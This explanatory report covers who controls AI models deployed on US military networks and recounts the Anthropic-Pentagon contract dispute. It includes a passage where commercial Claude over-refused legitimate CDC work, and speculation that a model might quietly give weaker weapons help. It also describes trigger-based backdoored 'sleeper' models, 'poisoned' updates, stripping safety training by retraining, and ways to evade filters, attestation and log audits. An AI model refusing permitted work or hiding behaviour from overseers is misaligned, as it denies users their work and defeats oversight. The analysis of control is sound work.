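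Under a standard commercial purchase, the developer should file a claim asking the contracting officer to interpret the restriction. It can also report the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and withhold anything the contract does not require, such as an optional new model, but it would normally have to keep the existing service running. If the officer sides with the office, an appeal could easily take more than a year, and most of the contract would be over by then.

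The developer could stop at the end of month five and claim that the government's breach excused it. The office would probably demand in writing that it resume work, then terminate the contract for cause. If a replacement cost $2.5 million a month, the office could charge the developer the extra $500,000 for each of the remaining 19 months, or $9.5 million, plus other losses. If a tribunal later found that the office had seriously breached the contract, the developer would probably owe nothing. Few companies would take that risk without very good evidence of the breach, and the best evidence on a classified network belongs to the government.

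If the office had used an other transaction agreement, the outcome would depend on what the developer had negotiated. For example, the agreement might give the government 30 days to correct a breach and then let the developer leave after 60 days' notice. Under those terms, the developer could lawfully stop in month eight, three months after its first complaint. The forbidden tracking might continue during those three months unless the agreement also allowed the developer to suspend the disputed use.

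If the model reached the office through a prime contractor, the developer would write to that company and might be able to suspend its licence within days. The contractor would then have to find another model, persuade the office to stop the tracking, or face a claim for failing to deliver, and it would probably prefer to find another model. The developer would be out of the project fairly quickly, but the tracking might resume with a competitor's system.

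### Designing a right to halt

A halt clause needs a trigger, and the narrowest would be documented use for a purpose the contract forbids. The military would object that the developer could misread fragments of secret work and stop a legitimate operation. The clause could partly answer that objection by requiring written evidence and giving the office ten days to explain. A refusal to explain could also be a trigger, which would help a developer that cannot see the network. A right to leave for any reason would avoid arguments about evidence, but the military would fear that a company might use it under pressure from its staff, its investors or a foreign government.

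Notice could go privately to the contracting officer and one senior official, so that a dispute would not reveal an operation. During the notice period, the office would suspend only the disputed use and keep the rest of the service. Commanders would object that even a partial pause could lead to deaths.

A halt clause could copy an existing procurement rule on bid protests. When a losing bidder makes a timely protest to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, the agency must normally suspend work on the new contract. According to the Department of Energy's *Protests, Disputes, and Appeals* (2025), the head of the contracting activity can authorise the work to continue, but cannot delegate that decision and must find in writing either that continuing serves the best interests of the United States or that urgent circumstances will not allow the agency to wait. A halt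 clause would preferably include only the urgency ground, which is stricter. The comparison is imperfect because protests usually come before the military has begun to depend on the product.

A handover period would let the military replace the developer without a gap in service. The developer might keep permitted services running for 180 days at the same price, including security fixes. The military would object that it could need longer to test and approve the new model and retrain its staff. The contract could let the government extend the period once, by 90 days. The period could be shorter where a competitor's model already runs on the same network.

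A neutral decision-maker is likely to meet the most resistance. The FAR disputes clause allows mediation, arbitration or independent fact-finding only if both sides agree, and the GSA terms exclude binding arbitration unless agency guidance authorises it. An other transaction agreement could name a panel of three people with security clearances and give it 30 days to decide. The military would object that its members would not be accountable for the consequences of stopping an operation.

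The panel could therefore decide only the factual question of whether the office used the model for the forbidden purpose. A senior official could still order the use to continue during the handover period, but would have to sign the order and send it to the congressional defence committees. The developer could leave when the period ended. The Pentagon might refuse even this version, because a company that is free to leave can bargain over policy by threatening to do so.

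## Who controls the model and the data once they are on a military network?

Whoever runs the computers has most of the control over a model on a military network. If the developer hands over the weights, only the military can read the requests. If the developer runs the model as a service, it can filter requests or cut them off, and commanders have to plan for that possibility. Contract rules on data decide who owns the prompts and answers, and can make it harder for a developer to look for misuse.

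An outside custodian or auditor might satisfy both sides. Similar arrangements exist for commercial software, bank records and nuclear weapons, but neither the court's account of Anthropic's deployment nor OpenAI's published terms include one.

### Four ways to deploy a model

A developer can deliver its weights to a classified cloud, a set of data centres cut off from the public internet and usually run by a contractor for the government. Or the developer can keep running the model itself, along with its own safety systems. A smaller model can run on a laptop, vehicle or weapon in the field. The military can also run an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In the table, "host" means the contractor or cloud provider that operates the computers.

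| | Weights handed over to a classified cloud | Cloud service with the developer's safety stack | Model on a device in the field | Open-weight model run by the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Gov | OpenAI's service, by its own account | OpenAI rules this out | Meta's Llama, open to US agencies since 2024 |
| Who can see prompts? | The military and its host | The military, its host and the developer's filters; how much the developer's staff can read is unclear | The operator, and anyone who later collects the device's records | The military and its host |
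| Who can block a request? | The military; the model may also refuse | The developer or the military; the model may also refuse | The military, with filters it installed in advance; the model may also refuse | The military; the model may also refuse, unless the military retrains it |
| Who can change the model? | The developer trains a new version, and the military decides whether to install it | The developer, possibly after military testing | The military, when it next updates the device | The military |
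| Who can switch it off? | The military or its host | The developer or the military | The operator; nobody else if the radio link fails | The military or its host |
| Who can detect a forbidden use? | The military and its host; the developer only if someone tells it | The military, and the developer if its filters or staff recognise the use | The military, afterwards, if the device kept records | The military and its host |

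Whoever holds a model's weights can weaken or remove its trained refusals by retraining it. Researchers showed in 2023 that retraining a commercial model on as few as ten chosen examples could remove much of its safety training. A contract can forbid the military to retrain a model it hosts, but the developer would have trouble detecting a breach. Licences for open-weight models usually allow retraining.

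A device in the field is hard for anyone to control. Jamming can cut its radio link, so a model on a drone may have to keep running when nobody can reach it. An enemy who captures the device may be able to copy the model's weights. The developer and the military therefore both have a reason to keep their most capable models off such devices, but a soldier without a connection cannot use a model hosted in the cloud.

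A military that uses an open-weight model does not have to fear interruption, because no company can withdraw a copy that the military already has. But the military has to test, secure and maintain the model itself or pay someone else to do it. Open models have also usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a developer handing over its weights. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025. Anthropic gave it the same safety testing as its other models, according to the company's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it refuses less often than ordinary Claude models when users give it classified material.

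Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the static copy or see the prompts, so its limits on Pentagon use depended only on its contract.

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government did not rebut it and relied on his description of Pentagon testing in its own argument. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

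The court describes one occasion on which an Anthropic executive questioned a military operation, in a conversation with a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of its model, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. A developer that cannot see prompts depends on conversations like this to learn how the military uses its model. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a risk, so a developer can lose its customer's trust by asking.

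The best-known refusal in the dispute came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The episode shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate users, but it reveals little about Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything.

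### What OpenAI says about its cloud service

OpenAI says it keeps running the safety stack around its model and does not give the Pentagon models without safety training. If so, OpenAI can block a request on a classified network, which Anthropic could not do.

These claims rest on OpenAI's own announcement, which leaves open who operates the cloud, whether that operator could bypass the filters, and whether OpenAI's cleared staff can read prompts or see only alerts and totals. The Pentagon might also insist on testing each new classifier before OpenAI installs it, as it does with each new Claude model, and the testing could delay an urgent fix. OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many requests its filters blocked in a year or by letting a cleared outsider test the filters with requests that break the rules.

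OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need the model on board. That seems right for a weapon that must work when its radio link fails, but less convincing for one that stays connected, because a model in the cloud could choose a target and send the coordinates to a distant drone within seconds. A drone could also carry a small model from another firm and follow a plan that OpenAI's model had written. Keeping models off field devices therefore rules out some autonomous weapons, but OpenAI needs its contract and filters to deal with the others.

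### The enforcement dilemma

A developer with remote control over a model can enforce its limits on use, but the military then has reason to fear that the developer will cut off access. Without remote control, the developer has to trust the military to observe those limits, though the military can depend on the model. Good engineering can reduce this conflict but probably cannot remove it, because a developer that can stop forbidden requests can also stop permitted ones.

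Suppose an office sends a model 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 serve a forbidden purpose. A filter catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it flags 9 forbidden requests and about 100 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt legitimate work about 100 times a day, possibly during an operation. If the filter sent the flagged requests to reviewers instead, two people could probably read all 109 in a day without interrupting any work, but the forbidden requests would go through before anyone read them.

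Many hospitals let doctors override the lock on a patient's record in an emergency, and the computer logs each override for later review. A military filter could make a similar compromise by holding a flagged request until an officer overrode it. The officer would lose a few seconds, and an inspector or the developer would learn of the override afterwards. An officer determined to break the rules could still do so, but would leave evidence.

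Anthropic may have proposed a much slower process. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Commanders could reasonably object to needing a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

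Anthropic's lack of remote control did not reassure the Pentagon. On 17 March 2026 Michael warned in a declaration that the company might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared a "poisoned" update, a new version in which Anthropic had hidden harmful behaviour. MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* reports that the government also cited the opacity and fast pace of AI development and its own loss of trust in Anthropic.

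The technical part of this fear is reasonable. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The Pentagon tests new versions of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compares the answers with baseline results and human answers. Testers would miss this kind of flaw if none of their prompts contained the trigger.

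But any developer could hide such a flaw, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on trust, which the two courts weighed differently.

The military has some protection against a bad update, because a static model keeps working until someone replaces it. The Pentagon can keep the old version while it tests the new one, and can give the same tasks to another firm's model to look for differences. Hegseth wants to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves less time for such tests.

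### Data under the GSA's clause

The military also wants to control the prompts its staff type into a model, because they can reveal secret plans. Those prompts are often the best evidence of misuse, so rules that hide them from the developer can also hide breaches. The GSA has written detailed public rules on the subject in its contract clause 552.239-7001. The clause covers purchases through the GSA, which could include purchases by a Pentagon office, but not agreements that the Pentagon negotiates itself.

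The GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have banned refusals based on a developer's own policies, but it did not require the developer to retrain the model or alter its weights. A developer would probably have had to turn off filters that enforced its policies, but could have left in place the refusals the model learned in training. The GSA left the licence paragraph open to negotiation, so an agency and its contractor could have changed the licence for a particular order.

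The GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence in its second draft, published on 17 June, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. The GSA issued the final text on 28 September. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the government's right under that text simply as a licence to use the model and does not mention a ban on refusals.

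The GSA adopted the final clause as a "class deviation", which takes effect as policy without formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The agency plans a formal rule later, so the terms could change again.

The final clause overrides the contractor's commercial terms wherever the two conflict (Mondaq, 2026), so a developer's use restrictions remain vulnerable. A ban on domestic surveillance may not conflict with a plain licence to use the model, but the government could argue that it does. A developer would be safer if the agency wrote the restriction into the order itself.

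The clause mostly gives ownership of the data to the government and ownership of the model to the developer. Suppose an agency pays a developer to fine-tune a model (train it further) on 50,000 of the agency's reports. The government owns the reports and the model's answers, and the developer keeps its original model. The developer must reserve the fine-tuned version for the government, and it may not use the reports to improve its public model unless the contract expressly allows this. It may keep general improvements that do not derive from the reports or reveal anything in them. A better training method its engineers developed during the work would probably qualify.

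When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data along with any fine-tuned weights, backups and search indexes, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The weights must be deleted because the model may have memorised passages from the government's reports, and nobody can reliably remove individual passages from the weights. The March draft also required the contractor to certify the deletion in writing. It did not require the government to certify that it had deleted its copy of the developer's model, so a developer that hands over weights should negotiate for that separately.

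The portability rules make it easier for the government to switch contractors by requiring them to let it export its data in open or standard formats that another firm's system can read. The final clause also gives the government the right to suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had limited suspension to the period before the contractor fixed a performance problem. FedScoop reports that if the government terminates an order because the contractor defaulted, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system cannot exceed 25% of the order.

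Contractors must also give the government 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing one model with another. If the model's provider announces that it will retire a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days. It has seven days to report a change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less accurate. The March draft also called for reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days of access to a major new version before the old one was withdrawn. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires a contractor to make best efforts to provide access to the successor when an outside provider retires a model. Early access gives an agency time to test an update, although a developer that had secretly poisoned the update would not disclose it.

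The data rules can make a developer's limits harder to enforce. The March draft called for "eyes off" handling, under which a contractor's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Contractors also could not use the data to inform their "strategy, operations or other business decisions". A developer that read prompts to check for forbidden uses and then decided to end the contract might have broken both rules.

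Under the final clause, hosting, support and security firms may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer that wants to look for misuse should therefore have the contract list monitoring as a task. Logs may be easier to keep. The government owns data outputs, but Mondaq reports that the GSA removed logs and metadata from the definition of that term. However, the clause defines "government usage context" to cover information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works. Logs of a secret project might well fall under that definition.

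The clause places fewer duties on a developer that never handles government data. The software trade group BSA objected that resellers and hosts could not comply with most duties in an earlier draft, because only the original developer controls the measures involved. PSC called some of the duties on open-weight developers unworkable. An open-weight developer may not know which agencies have downloaded its model. The final clause generally passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that hands over its weights may therefore avoid most of these duties, but the clause gives it no way to see how the government uses the model.

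### Could someone else hold the model?

Five proposals would give part of the control over the model and data to someone other than the developer and the military: escrow, a third-party custodian, shared keys, secure hardware and an outside audit of logs. Each has been tried in another field. Most military AI contracts are secret, so some may already use one of these arrangements.

#### Escrow

For decades, companies have used software escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of a program's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an AI service, the agent would hold the model's weights and the software needed to run them, and would regularly check that the copy worked. The military could then more easily accept a developer's right to halt, because it would have a backup if the developer left.

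Escrow does little for the developer, however, because the developer loses control of the weights once the escrow agent releases them. A contract could limit the release to a 180-day handover, after which the military would have to delete its copy. It should also specify whether the agent releases the weights if the developer halts over a forbidden use, since a release would let the military continue the disputed use.

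#### A third-party custodian

A custodian would keep the weights permanently and run the model for the military under rules that both sides had accepted. Palantir and Amazon did something similar when they hosted Claude for defence agencies. But they are military contractors with their own business to protect, and their role was to serve the customer, with no duty to be neutral. A non-profit research centre might be more independent of industry, although one that depends on Pentagon funding would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon.

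The United States once kept its nuclear weapons in civilian custody, separate from the military. The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of them in 1947, and in 1948 President Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces. In 1951, during the Korean War, he sent some bomb cores to the Air Force. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. They had argued that they needed the weapons ready for immediate use, and commanders would probably say the same about an AI system in a crisis. The comparison is imperfect because the commission was part of the government, while an AI custodian might be a private body.

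#### Shared keys

Several parties could control a model by encrypting its weights and dividing the key among them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. For three holders, any two of whom can recover the key, it works with a straight line:

*y = s + ax*

Here *s* is the secret key and *a* is a random number. Suppose *s* is 7 and *a* is 4. The developer receives the value of *y* at *x* = 1, which is 11. The military receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 15, and an independent panel receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 19. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key, 7, where the line crosses *x* = 0. In practice the calculation uses very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

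This would give each side some of what it wants. The developer could not stop the model alone, because the military and the panel could still recover the key together, but the military would need the agreement of either the panel or the developer to start it. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963 had a simpler form of shared control, which required one key from a British officer and another from an American.

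Encryption doesn't fully protect the weights, because the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Whoever controls the computer might then copy them and no longer need the key. The system could erase the key every 90 days and require two holders to renew it, but a forbidden use discovered on day 10 could then continue for another 80 days. The military would also worry about a renewal date that fell during a war.

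#### Secure hardware

Some processors can keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's operator cannot easily read them. They can also produce a signed record of which software is running, a process called attestation. The key that decrypts the model's weights could be released only when that record showed the agreed filters in place. Apple uses attestation for its private cloud AI service, and Nvidia sells AI chips with related features, so the basic technology is already in commercial use.

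Attestation is less suited to a military that distrusts the developer and houses the servers itself. In 2025 academic researchers broke several leading designs by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory of servers they physically controlled. A military could do the same, although it would be deliberately breaching its contract in a fairly obvious way. Attestation also cannot show why someone made a request. It can show that a filter is running, but the filter still has to recognise the forbidden use.

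#### An outside audit of logs

An audit may be the easiest proposal for a military to accept, because the auditor would not need any power to interrupt the model. Cleared auditors would read records on the classified network and tell the developer only whether they had found a breach. Some of the necessary tools already exist. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, which the Pentagon could let an auditor read. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the GSA's final clause requires contractors to make an audit trail available to the government when a model works through intermediate steps. That trail summarises the steps the system recorded but need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

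Random checks alone would miss most small abuses. In the example of the office that sends 100,000 requests a day, one request in 10,000 serves a forbidden purpose. The chance that a random sample of *n* requests includes at least one of them is:

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ*

A sample of 1,000 requests would have only about a 10% chance of including a forbidden one. The auditor would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Reading the requests flagged by the filter would work much better, since 9 of the roughly 109 flagged each day would be forbidden. An auditor could also follow one user's requests over several weeks, which might reveal a project that isn't apparent from any single request.

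The closest precedent comes from banking. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT negotiated for an outside audit and for its own representatives to watch the searches and stop improper ones. A 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union let independent overseers review searches in real time and block them. A private supplier can therefore gain the right to monitor a secret government programme, and even to intervene in it.

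SWIFT had advantages that an AI developer may lack. The Treasury needed a steady supply of new records, so SWIFT kept some leverage after the first delivery. Its overseers also had a narrower task, which was to check whether each search had a link to terrorism. Privacy groups still questioned the independence of the first outside auditor, Booz Allen Hamilton, because it did so much other work for the US government. A military AI audit would face the same problem, since most firms with enough cleared staff also depend on defence contracts.

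An auditor would also need to know that the logs were complete. If the military holds the weights, it could run a second, unlogged copy, and the first copy's logs would show no sign of it.

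## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits?

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two. The government then tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every firm that does business with the US military. Meanwhile, the two sides were still exchanging contract drafts, and the military was using Claude in a war. Most of the detail comes from emails and sworn statements filed in Anthropic's lawsuits. The fullest account of them is in a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled for Anthropic, so her emphasis favours the company, but she describes most of the facts as undisputed.

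### The July 2025 agreement and the autumn demand

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the GSA approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. In August the company and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work already contained its two limits.

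During talks in the autumn about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic later dated this demand to September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company agreed to drop every restriction except the two limits.

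The Pentagon had therefore changed its position on terms it had previously accepted. It was entitled to, because a buyer can ask for new terms in a new deal, and a platform open to the whole department is a much larger commitment than a tool for specialist analysts.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the two exchanged emails from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop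 them, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the two sides later gave starkly different versions of a discussion about a nuclear attack. All three accounts may describe the same conversation.

In an emergency, the Pentagon could ask for an exception to the limit by telephone, but a commander could not plan a missile defence around getting one. The parties could have avoided this problem by writing an exception for missile defence into the contract.

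Several weeks of delay followed, partly because Amodei was ill in December (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*). On 14 January Michael wrote to ask whether Anthropic had moved closer to the Pentagon's position. Amodei replied the next day and explained his proposed guardrails in detail. He doubted the reliability of autonomous weapons. He also had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

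Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. If he meant that literally, an exception for missile defence alone would not have satisfied him.

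Amodei objected that US law does permit some domestic surveillance. On 15 February he wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026)). Later that month he complained that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

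Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on democracies' use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with *The New York Times*. Hegseth issued his any-lawful-use order on 9 January, and news reports quoted him saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to what senior officials were telling the press.

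### The question about an overseas operation

Michael's other grievance was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. The court does not identify the operation, but press reports in February linked the question to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The record does not show what the executive was worried about. The question may have been whether Claude could do the work, or whether the operation was lawful or right. Before the February orders, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

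Michael also wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted the use. If so, officials had some reason to wonder why a supplier was asking about it during operations, and whether the supplier might object more strongly next time. The incident gave the Pentagon a reason to seek assurances, which Amodei then supplied. But the executive only asked a question, which is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation.

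### The ultimatum and the refusal

The Pentagon asked for an answer, and on 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not suggest that its models were unsafe or open to tampering. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

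Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats make sense as ways to put pressure on a supplier, but it is hard to see how the same security assessment could find Anthropic both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

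The Pentagon then made what it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The latter claim is consistent with the episode involving the software supplier only if the executive's question was not an objection.

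### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period, although Amodei had already offered to help.

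A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban. Hegseth also wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

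Several civilian agencies acted quickly, though most of them had no part in the argument over military use. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. By the following week, the Treasury had removed the company's models, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, had issued stop-work orders.

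OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei attacked this deal in an internal memo, which *The Information* published on 4 March. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*, he also explained the dispute to his staff by saying that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, whereas OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, had. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reports that he apologised for the memo on 5 March.

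Semafor reported that the leak infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out the threatened designation. But Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March, and the record contains no evidence that officials had seen the memorandum by then. The leak may have done more damage to the negotiations, which were still going on.

### Two designations and a "very close" deal

On 4 March, Anthropic received two notices dated 3 March. Hegseth had used two laws: 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) sets out. Anthropic had to challenge the notices in different courts.

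The formal designation under section 3252 was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that Amodei argued contractors could therefore still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft took a similar view and kept Anthropic's technology in its non-defence products. Anthropic was the first American company known to have received such a designation.

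On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. He also told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence firms.

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that Amodei had resumed negotiations. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Michael then publicly denied that any talks were active. The talks failed, and a person familiar with them told reporters that the administration's public attacks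 on the company were partly to blame.

The 4 March email is hard for the Pentagon to explain. Michael may have hoped that a signed contract would let Hegseth withdraw the designation. A contract is an ordinary way to settle a dispute over terms, but it would not remove a danger of sabotage, because a company willing to sabotage its customer could still do so after signing. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If officials believed that in early March, they had little reason to pursue a deal.

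### The Michael memorandum

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's post. Two other senior officials relied on it when they recommended the designation. Michael was also the official negotiating with the company. His financial disclosures showed stock in Anthropic's competitor xAI, according to The Next Web, which cites *The Guardian* and ProPublica. Neither fact makes his reasons wrong, but both are reasons to want more independent support for the memorandum than it has.

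Michael wrote that the department at first faced a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". In his account, the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations, then began to use the talks for publicity. Finally, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of its technology during active operations. By that point, Michael considered the company an "unacceptable national security threat".

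#### Terms stricter than the law

Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by restricting lawful operations. The company answered that it wanted two limits agreed in advance and did not want to decide on individual missions. The limits would have denied commanders some lawful options, so the complaint has some merit. However, the same limits had applied since the Pentagon first used Claude Gov, and the department had not treated them as a security problem. The Pentagon could also have bought a different model, which Anthropic never disputed.

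#### Disabling or altering Claude

The government's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its limits. Michael warned that Claude was a black box controlled by a hostile company and could contain "backdoors". Anthropic replied that it had no access to the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems, and the government did not contest this.

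The claim would have been reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, which its provider can usually switch off, so Michael may have misunderstood how the Pentagon received Claude. Anthropic could have corrected him, but it did not see the memorandum until after it sued.

#### Drift

Michael also feared "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Engineers usually use the word for a model's gradual loss of accuracy as its training data goes out of date. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static.

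A static model can still become less useful. For example, a model trained before an enemy changed its radar might misread reports about the new equipment. But every supplier's model has this problem, and the remedy is a newer version.

#### Updates and the company's values

A newer version could be a "poisoned" update, and the government later made this risk its main argument. Michael's memorandum had already mentioned hard-to-detect changes by the vendor. On a podcast in early March, he also said a rogue developer could "poison the model," according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic pointed to the Pentagon's own tests of each new version. The Pentagon also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and government lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

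On the same podcast Michael gave a different reason. He said Anthropic's values and culture might have given its model a "policy bias", and that he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons. He did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets, a use that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have forbidden.

This may be the hardest of his concerns to dismiss. A model trained to be cautious about weapons could give engineers slightly worse help without anybody intending sabotage, and a contract clause would not prevent that. The military could check for this by comparing Claude's work with that of other models. But Anthropic said, and nobody disputed, that outside the negotiations over its limits, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

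The commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came closest to being evidence of such a problem. Amodei told Michael during the negotiations that the company had almost fixed the issue. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

#### An approval role

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" came from the December offer of exceptions by telephone. Anthropic denied seeking any control beyond its usage policy. The disagreement is partly about wording. The company would have approved only exceptions to its own limits, so the great majority of operations would never have involved it, but in the rare case that did, a commander would have needed its permission.

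#### Hostile publicity

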